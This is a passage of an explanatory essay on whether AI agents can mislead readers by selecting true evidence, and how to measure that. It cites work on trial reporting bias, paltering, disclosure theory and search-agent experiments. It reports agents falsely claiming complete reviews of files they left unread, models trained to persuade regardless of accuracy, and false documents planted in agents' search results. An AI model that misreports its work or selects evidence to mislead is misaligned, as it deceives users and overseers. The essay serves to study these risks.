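# Can generative AI cherry-pick evidence at a scale that overwhelms human judgement, and how would one measure it?

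## What it means to mislead with selected evidence

Cherry-picking means choosing evidence because it favours a conclusion and leaving out evidence that does not. It requires no false statement. Generative AI, meaning software that writes text or makes images on request, allows cherry-picking on a larger scale because it can search far more documents than a person can read and write up the results in minutes. It might be able to build a well-documented case for almost any conclusion using only true statements. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can do this and whether people could tell.

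Antidepressants are a good example because drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use for approval, so the agency's records include unpublished trials. De Vries and colleagues used those records to assemble 105 trials for *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (2018). The FDA judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were presented as successes, because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced a disappointing main outcome with a better secondary one. Eleven more used wording that softened the result. Only four stated plainly that the drug had done no better than placebo.

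Suppose someone writes a report on these drugs that cites the 52 published positive trials and the four plain failures. Every citation is accurate and no sentence is false, but the report omits 48 of the 52 trials that were not positive. A reader who counts the cited trials finds that 52 of 56, or 93%, were positive. In the FDA's record the figure is 53 of 105, about half.

Companies, authors and journals may have created this gap together without anyone planning it, and later researchers widened it by citing the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones. The conclusion that antidepressants work may still be right, and de Vries and colleagues themselves call them an effective treatment. But the missing trials make the evidence look stronger and more consistent than it is, which matters to a patient weighing a modest benefit against side effects.

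Selected evidence can mislead even when no trial is left out. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking by trialists and meta-analysts can drive conclusions about intervention efficacy*, describe 21 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain. One trial alone had 68 different results for pain intensity, any of which a reviewer could have entered into a pooled analysis. By deliberately picking one result per trial, the team could move the pooled effect from −0.45 to −0.06. The effect is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores, and a negative number means less pain. An effect of −0.45 makes gabapentin look effective, while −0.06 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who checked only for missing trials would find nothing wrong with either result.

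### Cherry-picking, paltering, omission and lying

Research on deception traditionally distinguished lying by commission, which means making a false statement, from lying by omission, which means failing to disclose something relevant. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied another form, paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. In the paper's example, a business's sales have grown for ten years, but its owner expects them to be flat next year. If a negotiating partner asks about next year, an owner who predicts growth is lying, while one who replies that sales have grown steadily for a decade is paltering. If the partner instead remarks that growth will surely continue and the owner keeps quiet, that is omission.

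Cherry-picking is a way of choosing evidence, whereas paltering means misleading a listener with true statements. They often go together, but a speaker can palter in a single evasive sentence with no body of evidence behind it. A researcher who cherry-picks may sincerely believe the result, and is then using a bad method without being deceitful.

Cherry-picking is also easier to allege than to establish. Critics have accused the chemist Linus Pauling of quoting only the studies that suited his belief in vitamin C. *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* defends him, noting that in 1971 he pooled four placebo-controlled trials on the common cold and in another analysis concentrated on the two best. A later review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found that taking vitamin C regularly shortened adults' colds by 7.7%. Pauling's defender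 helped write that review, so the defence is not neutral. But good reviewers do pick the best trials, and the way to check whether a reviewer has instead picked the most convenient ones is to look at the trials left out and the rule that excluded them.

Honest advocates also select evidence. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Candor toward the tribunal*, a rule of conduct for lawyers, forbids false statements to a court but does not require an impartial account, since the opposing party ordinarily presents the other side. But in an *ex parte* proceeding, where a judge hears only one side (on a request for a temporary restraining order, for instance), the lawyer must disclose all the material facts they know, including adverse ones. Someone who reads an AI-written report alone is in much the same position as that judge, and may not realise that they have seen only one side.

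### How well paltering works between people

Rogers and colleagues tested paltering in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students played the owners of a piece of land, and each faced a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial building. The buyer always intended to build commercially. When the sellers asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth, some claimed they would build housing, and some gave a reply that was true but beside the point: "We have only ever developed residential property before."

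Afterwards, 92% of the sellers who had heard the truth believed that the buyer would build commercially, compared with 8% of those who had heard the palter and 3% of those who had heard the lie. The lowest price that sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. With fewer than thirty sellers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between paltering and lying, but the results for both were far from those for the truth. The sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyer's plan. They then rated the palterers nearly as dishonest as the liars.

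People can usually recognise a palter when they have all the facts. In a pilot study, Rogers and colleagues gave 100 people definitions of the different kinds of deception and asked them to classify scenarios. One scenario concerned a used car that had failed to start twice in the past year but had started without trouble the week before, in very cold weather. On average, participants classified 2.58 out of three palters correctly. They had been told about the breakdowns, whereas the land sellers knew only what the buyer told them.

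Another experiment, with 550 participants, suggests that people palter because they are more reluctant to lie than to mislead with true statements. Participants imagined selling the same car and could either admit the breakdowns or mislead the buyer. Among participants whose misleading option was a true but evasive message, 71% chose it. Among those whose option was a lie, 55% did, even though the lie gave them a better chance of a sale (80% against 60%).

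The paper also includes a survey of 184 executives, in which 52% said that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21% said the same of outright lying. It calls for more caution than the experiments. One co-author, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of data fabrication in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators state who handled which data, three of her four co-authors say that she helped collect data for this survey but not for the paper's other studies, and the fourth does not know.

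All of this concerns a single hidden fact that one person knew and the other could not look up. In a large body of public documents, anyone can often find the contrary evidence, but a reader has to suspect that it exists before looking for it.

### What a machine adds

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a request by producing text piece by piece. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training and what the user supplies. An AI agent is a language model that works in several steps with tools such as search, choosing each step itself. For example, it sends a query, reads the results, and either searches again or starts writing. A deep research agent is an AI agent that searches for sources and writes a cited report from them.

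The persuader is the person or system that selects and presents evidence, and the receiver is whoever reads it. The evidence store is everything the persuader can search and choose from, such as the open web, a library of journal articles or a company's archive. Nobody can list everything on the open web, so anyone measuring selection has to fix a smaller set of documents, the candidate pool, and treat it as the whole evidence. The choice of pool affects how much selection is found. For example, a report that faithfully covers all 77 published antidepressant trials shows no selection of studies if the pool is published trials, but if the pool is the FDA's 105 trials, the report omits 28, of which 27 were unfavourable.

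A program can cherry-pick evidence without having any goal of its own. A user may ask for one side of a question, a company may train its model to favour its own products, or a search tool may rank agreeable pages higher without anyone intending it. In each case, the test is whether the program would still have used a document if its finding had been the opposite.

### True statements and the conclusion they suggest

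Fact-checkers mostly check one statement at a time, so they measure statement-level accuracy, the share of statements in a text that are true. Conclusion-level accuracy is whether the overall conclusion those statements suggest is true. In the imagined antidepressant report, all 56 citations are accurate, but the success rate it suggests is more than 40 percentage points too high.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between "local" and "global" truth in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They found that a model under a truth constraint (an instruction or training that limits it to accurate statements) could still raise belief in conspiracy theories, though less effectively. They point out that people cannot check claims in the middle of a conversation. Checking would not help much anyway when the claims are accurate, because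 a fact-checker would have nothing to flag. Costello and colleagues worry about paltering "at scale", with a model drawing on a vast supply of useful truths.

The receiver's mistake in such cases is called selection neglect, which means treating selected evidence as if it were a fair sample. Ten favourable studies mean a great deal if they are the only ten anyone has run, but very little if someone picked them out of a thousand, and they look the same either way. Machines can also draw the wrong conclusion from true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents reading truthful social media posts often accepted claims that the posts did not establish.

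When a disputed question has no agreed answer, the conclusion has to be compared with the full-record belief, which is what a person would believe after a fair view of the whole candidate pool.

### Four questions, and what "overwhelms" would mean

The worry that AI will cherry-pick evidence involves four questions. Researchers can test each one separately, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

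To test whether a system can find enough favourable evidence, an experimenter can give an agent a candidate pool, assign it a conclusion and count how much true support it returns. The agent should fail for some conclusions because the pool contains too little support for them. If the FDA's record had held three positive trials instead of 53, no search could have produced a long list of successes.

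Favourable evidence misleads people only if they see it and it affects what they believe, so researchers also need to measure that effect. They can ask participants how strongly they believe a claim, let them read the evidence or discuss it with a model, and ask again. They need an active control, a comparison group that has a conversation of similar length about an unrelated matter, in case answers drift on their own. They should also record the claim count (the number of fact-checkable statements in one conversation or text), since volume may account for part of the effect. Finally, they need a group that sees a fair selection from the same pool of evidence. Good evidence fairly presented ought to change minds too, so without this group researchers cannot distinguish misleading people from informing them.

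Another question is whether informed people can tell what is missing. Anyone can check a citation by opening the source, but finding an omission requires an independent search of the store of evidence, and sometimes the store that most people can reach is itself incomplete. For example, de Vries and colleagues write that without the FDA's reviews, nobody could have concluded that the ten antidepressant trials that became successes in print were anything else.

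Finally, does the effect last outside experiments, where people choose what to read, hear opposing views, ask friends and forget? An effect that looks large ten minutes after a conversation might be gone by the time anyone votes or fills a prescription.

A testable definition of "overwhelms human judgement" is that people stay misled even though they have reasonable time, knowledge and tools. The land sellers in the negotiation experiment were badly misled, but they do not meet this standard because they had no way to check what the buyer told them. Counting any shift in belief would be too broad, since it would include every successful advertisement, while requiring that nobody could ever discover the omission would make the claim impossible to confirm by experiment. To show the effect at scale, a study would also have to find it across many conclusions and many readers at little cost, since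 a skilled lobbyist can presumably already achieve it for one client.

In the antidepressant case, the test might give a doctor an afternoon to check the report, using the FDA's reviews and her own AI assistant. She would know that the report's writer may have been selective. If she still believes at the end of the afternoon that about nine in ten trials succeeded, the report has overwhelmed her judgement in the sense meant here. If she now puts the figure at about half, the report misled her at first but did not overwhelm her judgement.

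## Why selection gains force as the body of evidence grows

An AI agent may be able to search millions of documents, far more than the 105 trials in the FDA's antidepressant record. A small calculation shows how the number of documents available to search affects how strongly a list of favourable ones supports a claim.

Suppose every document in a store either supports or opposes a claim. Each document independently has a 0.6 probability of supporting the claim if it is true, and 0.4 if it is false. The receiver initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. A persuader then shows her ten genuine documents, all supporting the claim. How strongly should she now believe it?

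### The same ten documents from stores of different sizes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For one supporting document, the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the ten documents are a fair sample, their combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The receiver started at odds of 1 to 1, so she should end at about 58 to 1, a belief of 98%.

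Now suppose the persuader had 12 documents and picked the best ten. The receiver has learned only that at least ten of the 12 support the claim, and the probability of that is the sum of the probabilities for ten, 11 and 12:

- If the claim is true: 66 × 0.6¹⁰ × 0.4² + 12 × 0.6¹¹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹² ≈ 0.083
- If the claim is false: 66 × 0.4¹⁰ × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4¹¹ × 0.6 + 0.4¹² ≈ 0.0028

There are 66 ways to choose which two of the 12 documents oppose the claim, and 12 ways to choose which one does. Dividing 0.083 by 0.0028 gives a likelihood ratio of about 30, so the correct probability for the claim is 97%, and leaving out two documents has made little difference.

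With 1,000 documents, about 600 support the claim if it is true and about 400 if it is false. The persuader can find ten either way, so the receiver learns nothing from seeing them and should stay at 50%. Finding ten takes only slightly more reading if the claim is false. Someone reading documents at random would need to read about 25 on average, compared with about 17 if the claim is true.

| Documents in the store | Chance of at least ten supporting, claim true | Chance of at least ten supporting, claim false | Likelihood ratio | Correct belief |
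|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 58 | 98% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 0.28% | 30 | 97% |
| 15 | 40% | 3.4% | 12 | 92% |
| 20 | 87% | 24% | 3.6 | 78% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 82% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

A receiver who commits selection neglect assigns the claim a 98% probability in every row. Her error is about one percentage point when the store holds 12 documents and 48 points when it holds 1,000, although she has read the same ten documents and reasoned in the same way. Most of this increase occurs by the time the store holds 30 documents. A diligent person could read that many in a few days, so cherry-picking ten documents doesn't require a machine when the evidence is this evenly divided.

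Receivers seldom know how a persuader chose the evidence, and even a slight suspicion should matter a great deal. Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 99% chance that the sample is fair and a 1% chance that a persuader picked the best ten of 1,000 documents. If all ten support the claim, her belief in it should be 61%, far below the 98% it should be if she were certain the sample was fair. A fair sample would produce ten out of ten only 0.6% of the time even if the claim were true, whereas a persuader with 1,000 documents can almost always produce it. After seeing the list, she should therefore be about 77% sure that somebody picked it.

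A persuader can get round this by including some contrary evidence. Eight supporting documents and two opposing ones have a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁶, about 11, which gives a belief of 92% if the sample is fair. If the receiver again allows a 1% chance that the persuader chose exactly this mixture from a large store, her belief should fall only to 86%. A suspicious receiver therefore has more reason to believe the mixed list than one with only supporting documents.

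Real documents are not independent. Ten news articles about the same trial provide little more evidence than one, so even a fair sample of ten documents is often worth less than this arithmetic implies.

### Stronger documents or more of them

Documents also differ in strength. Suppose they report numerical results that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true value, and a persuader who wants a high figure shows the ten highest. If the store holds 1,000 results, those ten are the top 1% and average about 2.7 standard deviations above the true value. This average is the height of the standard bell curve where the top 1% begins (0.0267, at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean) divided by 0.01. The same method gives about 0.8 standard deviations for the top ten of 20 and 4.0 for the top ten of 100,000.

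| Results in the store | Average of the top ten, in standard deviations above the mean | Results more than two standard deviations above the mean | Share of documents that must favour a conclusion to yield ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 0 or 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | about 23 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | about 2,300 | 0.01% |

The top ten become more extreme only slowly as the store grows. A store 5,000 times larger makes them about five times as extreme. According to *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022), the distance of the single most extreme result from the mean generally grows roughly as √(2 ln n), where n is the number of results and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from a thousand results to a million raises that expression by only about 41%.

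The highest result rises slowly with the number of results only when extreme results are very rare, as they are under a normal distribution. Haghtalab and colleagues also consider the Laplace distribution, under which extreme results are more common. Under the Laplace distribution, the highest of 1,000 results lies about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean and the highest of 100,000 about 8.1, compared with 3.2 and 4.4 under the normal distribution. Bodies of evidence that contain many tiny studies, mistakes or frauds are probably closer to the Laplace distribution.

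The number of usable items, by contrast, grows in proportion to the body of evidence. If a treatment does nothing, results more than two standard deviations above the mean are roughly those that would pass the usual test of statistical significance. So 1,000 independent trials of a useless drug would yield about 23 apparent successes. Nobody runs that many, but researchers can get many results from one trial by measuring outcomes in different ways, as they did with gabapentin. These results overlap because they come from the same patients, so they offer less choice than the same number of separate trials would, though still plenty.

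A persuader with more favourable documents than it needs can also choose the ones that best suit each reader. Suppose one favourable document in 100 comes from a source that a particular reader trusts and fits her circumstances. A persuader with 23 favourable documents will probably have none that suit her, while one with 2,300 will have about 23. It can then choose a different set for the next reader.

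A larger body of evidence also lets a persuader defend more conclusions. A persuader who wants ten favourable documents can expect to find them among 20 only if half of the 20 support the conclusion. Among 100,000, support from one document in 10,000 is enough, and some of that support will exist only because authors make mistakes. This is the strongest reason to think that a machine could argue for almost any conclusion using true statements about real documents. But a reader may notice that ten documents are little evidence for a claim that thousands of people have written about.

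### When silence gives the persuader away

In theory, a sceptical reader can count a persuader's selection of evidence against them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) and work by Haghtalab and colleagues both build on it.

In a simple model, a seller's product has a test score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The seller can show the score or withhold it but cannot fake it. If buyers assume that a silent seller's score is average, at 50, every seller with a score above 50 will show it. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller scored below 50, so they lower their estimate to 25. Sellers with scores between 25 and 50 then do better by showing theirs, which lowers the estimate again, and so on until only a seller with a score of 0 has nothing to gain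 by disclosing it. Economists call this process unravelling. It makes sellers disclose everything although no law requires them to.

The same reasoning applies to documents. Suppose a persuader shows ten supporting documents. If the receiver knows that he holds 12 and could have shown them all, she should assume that the other two oppose the claim. Her likelihood ratio is then 1.5^(10 − 2), about 26, and her belief is 96%. If she knows that he holds 1,000, she should assume that the other 990 are unfavourable and reject the claim. To avoid this, the persuader has to show every supporting document, and the number of them then reveals whether the claim is true. If he holds 1,000 documents and only 400 support the claim, a receiver who knows the total has near-proof that the claim is false, because a true claim would have had about 600, although 400 would look overwhelming on their own.

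Unravelling stops when a persuader has an innocent reason to show only part of the evidence. Few readers want a report with 1,000 citations, so a short list does not look like concealment. Milgrom analysed a seller who can reveal only a fixed number of facts. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, he found that the seller always reveals the most favourable ones.

It also stops when the receiver does not know whether the persuader has anything to hide. Haghtalab and colleagues credit this point to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye and a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon. In the test-score example, suppose half of all sellers never had their product tested and buyers cannot tell which. Of every 100 sellers, 50 have no score to show, and their products average 50. If tested sellers hide every score below 41, about 21 more stay silent, with an average score of about 21. The 71 silent sellers then average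 about 41, so buyers value silence at 41, and any seller with a lower score gains by hiding it. Low scores stay hidden even though every buyer is perfectly rational. If nine sellers in ten had been tested, the cut-off would fall to about 24.

Someone who reads an AI-written report is usually in the same position as those buyers. When the report mentions no contrary trial, the agent may have left one out, it may have failed to find one, or there may be none. As search tools become more thorough, failure to find a trial becomes a less plausible explanation, and readers ought to judge omissions more harshly. They can do so only if they have some idea of what evidence was available, either from sampling the store themselves or from an opponent who has a reason to show them.

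### What a reader who corrects for selection can still learn

Selected evidence can still be useful to a reader who knows about the selection. Di Tillio and colleagues compare two readers who see the same number of results. One sees results drawn at random, and the other sees the highest results from a larger pool. Each result equals the true value plus a random error. The second reader knows the size of the pool, so she can subtract the average exaggeration. How much she can learn then depends on how much the highest result varies around its own average.

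Whether selection helps or harms the reader depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the best result varies less as the pool grows, with a standard deviation of 1 for a single random result and about 0.35 for the highest of 1,000. Selection then helps the reader, and with an unlimited pool she could learn the true value exactly from the best result alone. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.28, and selection harms her. Di Tillio and colleagues apply this to French teaching examinations in which candidates draw two subjects and answer on whichever they prefer. An examiner who allows for that choice may learn more about a candidate than one who sets a single subject at random.

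This result differs from the ten-document example, in which the receiver learned nothing from documents selected from a large store, because that example limits how strong a document can be. No document in it is more than 1.5 times as likely under a true claim as under a false one, so the best ten of 1,000 look the same in both cases. With normal errors there is no such limit, because a high enough result is many times more likely if the true value is high. A reader facing a large store should therefore give much more weight to evidence that a false claim would almost never produce, even in thousands of attempts, than to a large number of moderately favourable documents.

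To correct for selection, the reader also needs to know the pool size. A reader who thinks the ten results came from a pool of 20, when they came from 100,000, subtracts 0.8 standard deviations instead of 4.0 and overestimates the true value by 3.2. In one of Di Tillio and colleagues' models, the persuader chooses the pool size in secret, but the reader infers it from the cost of collecting results. If collecting them has become a thousand times cheaper and readers still judge the cost by human researchers, they will correct for a much smaller pool than the persuader used.

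#### Persuaders who also care about the truth

Many persuaders want their audience to be well informed and also to favour the persuader's side. In a paper that grew out of *Persuading with Anecdotes* (2021), Haghtalab and colleagues model an adviser who has many true pieces of information and can share only one. Adviser and listener both want the listener's action to fit the facts, but the adviser would like it shifted somewhat in one direction. The listener knows this and adjusts for it.

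The listener adjusts for the slant, so the adviser gains by choosing a slightly more slanted item, which leads the listener to adjust further. The process stops short of the most slanted item only because extreme items carry less precise information, which hurts the adviser too. With a large stock of evidence, even a small difference in preferences leads to heavily slanted choices, although the adviser very probably holds an item that matches the truth almost exactly. The listener is right on average, but her estimate is less precise than it could have been.

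An adviser with more evidence can therefore be less useful. Haghtalab and colleagues compare an expert whose preferences differ from the listener's with a like-minded friend who has only a few items. Under a normal distribution, the listener does better with the expert if the expert's stock is large enough. Under a Laplace distribution, she does better with the friend if the expert's preferences differ enough from hers. Her average squared error, in the paper's units, is 0.5 when a friend sends whichever of two items lies closer to the truth. It is about 1.6 when an expert always sends the most extreme item, even if the expert's stock is unlimited.

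Advisers in this model do better if they can commit in advance to a rule for selecting evidence, as a newspaper might do to protect its reputation. When they have many items to choose from, the best rule for common distributions is to send the most representative item, which also benefits the listener.

A binding rule offers less protection when the persuader cares only about the outcome. Economists study this case as Bayesian persuasion. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working and a regulator approves it if the chance reaches 50%. The company designs a trial that always succeeds if the drug works and succeeds three times out of seven if it does not, and it promises to publish the result either way. The trial succeeds 60% of the time, and after each success the chance that the drug works is exactly 50%. Across many such drugs, the regulator approves 60% although only 30% work, even though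 it knows exactly how the company designed the trial.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to test whether language models learn to reveal information strategically. One model tried to move another towards a position taken from debate datasets, and stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, generally moved the receiver further. Cheng and You also trained a small model with three billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, until its results were comparable to those of much larger models. The reward depended only on the receiver's final position, not on accuracy or completeness. The experiment therefore shows that persuasiveness is easy to train, but it does not isolate the effect of selecting true evidence. The receivers were also language models, although 45 people who reviewed the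 conversations generally found the receivers' changes of position reasonable.

#### Choosing which causes to mention

A choice of what to measure can still mislead readers who correct for exaggerated numbers. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, study a persuader who chooses which variables to show but gives accurate data on each of them. Their "sophisticated" reader accepts a causal explanation only if the data rule out all the alternatives.

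In their example, ability and social skills make people more likely both to take an MBA and to earn more, but the degree itself doesn't raise pay. A business school draws attention to work experience, which is unrelated to having an MBA in the population as a whole but related to it among people with the same pay. A reader who knows only about the degree, experience and pay will wrongly conclude that the degree and experience each raise pay, because no other explanation fits the pattern.

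To correct her belief that an MBA raises pay, her employer has to point out everything that leads people both to get MBAs and to earn more. If the employer mentions ability but not social skills, the degree still predicts pay among people of equal ability, and she keeps her belief. Burkovskaya and Starkov find that a persuader can often convince a reader of a causal link with one or two well-chosen variables, whereas correcting a false belief in one may take an unlimited number. No selection can convince a reader like her that causation runs opposite to its true direction. But a larger body of evidence gives the persuader more variables to choose from without reducing the number a critic has to point out.

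### Whether people make the correction

Most of these models assume that readers consider evidence they have not seen. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people do. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant had guessed, adding others only where needed to bring the total to three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

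Suppose the first number is 130 and the participant guesses "above". The other five are 110, 130, 150, 50 and 90, so the computer shows the first three. The four visible numbers average 130. But the participant can work out that the two hidden numbers are below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives an estimate of 110, which in this case is the exact average of all six.

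A control group received the same information with nothing hidden. In place of each missing number, their screens showed the average for its side, either 70 or 130. Those who saw only the selected numbers gave estimates that leaned clearly towards their first guess. If they had corrected for selection, their estimates would have been similar to the control group's.

Among participants who followed a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them altogether. This suggests that people either think of the missing evidence or don't, and Enke's further experiments support that reading. In one, he removed the selection problem by hiding numbers at random, and many participants still just averaged what they could see. In another, he made the visible numbers harder to average while keeping the hidden ones just as easy to infer, and more people ignored the hidden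 ones, even though they spent longer on the task. Having more numbers to average had the same effect. A short reminder to think about the numbers that were not on the screen reduced neglect by about half.

The experiment made it relatively easy to account for the hidden evidence. The selection rule was public, at most two of the six numbers were hidden, and anyone who thought about the hidden numbers could estimate them. Someone reading an AI-written report may know neither the selection rule nor the number of missing documents. A long report also gives her more to process, which made people more likely to neglect hidden evidence in Enke's experiments. On the other hand, his participants had no reason to distrust the computer, and people may be warier of a salesman or a political campaign. Enke also did not test what happens when the hidden share of the evidence grows from a third to 99%,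 as it does when a persuader shows ten documents out of 1,000. A reminder might still prompt a reader to think about the other 990, but it would not tell her what they contain.

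## How AI agents search for and assemble evidence

In the calculations above, the persuader could pick from the whole evidence store, but a deep research agent reads only a small part of it. The agent turns a user's question into search queries, receives a ranked list of results for each query, and opens some of those results. It may search again before writing its report. Each step leaves documents out, so the report can end up one-sided even if nobody intended it.

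Someone who wants an agent to cherry-pick can interfere at any step. Besides slanting the request or the ranking, they could tell the agent to stop once it has found ten successful antidepressant trials, or to leave failed trials out of the summary. Most research on how agents search and write concerns accidental bias, which researchers study by changing one step and recording what the agent does next.

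### A user's guess changes what the agent finds

Users can bias an agent's search just by mentioning the answer they expect. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this on collections of 19 to 29 documents. Each document was a sentence or two about invented people and events, so the models could not answer from memory. A search returned up to three documents, showing only a title and a nine-word extract of each. Agents had eight actions in total, and each search or opened document used one.

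Each collection contained balanced sets of documents supporting a right answer and a wrong one. In some runs the user only asked the question. In others the user also named the wrong person as the likely answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows how many percentage points each figure fell when the user named the wrong person. "Contrary evidence" means documents supporting the right answer.

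| Model | Fall in correct answers | Fall in runs where search returned contrary evidence | Fall in runs where the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 (Z.AI) | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
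| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 (Anthropic) | none detected | none detected | none detected |

The models went wrong at different points. Luna tended to repeat the name the user suggested in its queries, and a search tool that matches words will return documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu cannot tell whether the agent was looking for agreement or only reusing the user's words, but either way, the user gets a one-sided set of documents. Qwen3-Next's searches usually still returned the contrary documents, but it opened them less often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them in most runs, but still agreed with the user's guess in 45% of those runs.

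Telling agents to search for evidence against the leading answer raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points and GLM-5's by 30, although GLM-5 opened contrary documents hardly more often than before. Given the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened more of them, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. So a record of an agent opening documents on both sides is weak evidence that its answer is balanced.

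### Ranking and the choice of sources

In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, agents had only three actions, and the first page of results always held the same three documents: one for the right answer, one for the wrong answer and one that was irrelevant. Putting the misleading document ahead of the correct one raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full, so that they didn't have to search, they detected an effect of order in only one model. With the misleading document first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the correct document and in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't.

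Rank mattered much less for full deep research agents. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 research tasks, generated documents supporting a false conclusion for each, and inserted them into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker. Each agent ran on three models. The final reports endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2% of cases when the documents were near the top of the results and 64.5% when they were near the bottom. The two experiments' results probably differ because of how much the agents could read. An agent limited to three actions has to rely on the first result or two, whereas an agent on a long research task can read further down the list.

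A document's appearance made more difference. When the false documents looked like research papers, 61.0% of reports endorsed the conclusion, compared with 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing a paper to a prestigious institution instead of an obscure one raised the endorsement rate from 46.2% to 61.0%. In Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, the same change raised it from 8% to 54%.

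A single false document raised the average from zero to 54.7%, and three or five made the open-source agents only slightly more likely to adopt the conclusion. Because these documents were false, the experiment doesn't test cherry-picking, but it suggests that agents fail to weigh a lone source against everything else they have read. That failure would also help a persuader whose lone source was genuine.

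Agents differ widely in what they include even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared reviews by several tools against a benchmark of 102 articles. Claude cited 79 articles, Google's NotebookLM 41 and OpenAI's Codex 27. Claude covered all 18 articles classed as substantial, while Codex covered 13. One human reviewer ranked Claude's review first and Codex's last, but another ranked Codex's first. Every article named in these reviews exists, so checking for invented references would not have revealed that Codex left out five substantial articles.

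### Stopping early without saying so

An agent also has to decide whether to change direction and when to stop. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier steps along an unproductive line of search and asked them to continue. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long but irrelevant record and 100% with no record. The drop relative to the irrelevant record was much smaller in seven other models, at 3.6 to 17.4 points, and absent in one. An agent whose first few searches favour one side might similarly stay on that side, though the experiment did not test this.

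The stopping point matters because a reader can use it to judge how hard the agent had to look. In the earlier example, an agent reading at random would need about 25 documents to find ten that support a false claim. If the agent reported that only ten of the 25 documents it examined supported the claim, a reader could see that the evidence leaned against it. This works only if the agent truthfully reports how much it read.

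*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' accounts of their work with logs of what they had done. Twelve models each worked on up to five tasks, such as vetting a set of mathematical proofs or auditing the code of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to take in all at once. The study counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's log. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

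The final report claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the omission. Claude Opus 5 disclosed that its review was incomplete in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in three of 78. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

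If agents misreport how much of a folder they have read, readers have reason to doubt an agent's statement that it reviewed the available trials, even though searching the literature is a different task in which nobody expects an agent to read everything. Readers may also mistake deliberate omission for careless reading.

### Conclusions stronger than their sources

An agent that has found evidence on both sides can still write a one-sided report. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for conclusions that are firmer or broader than the cited documents justify.

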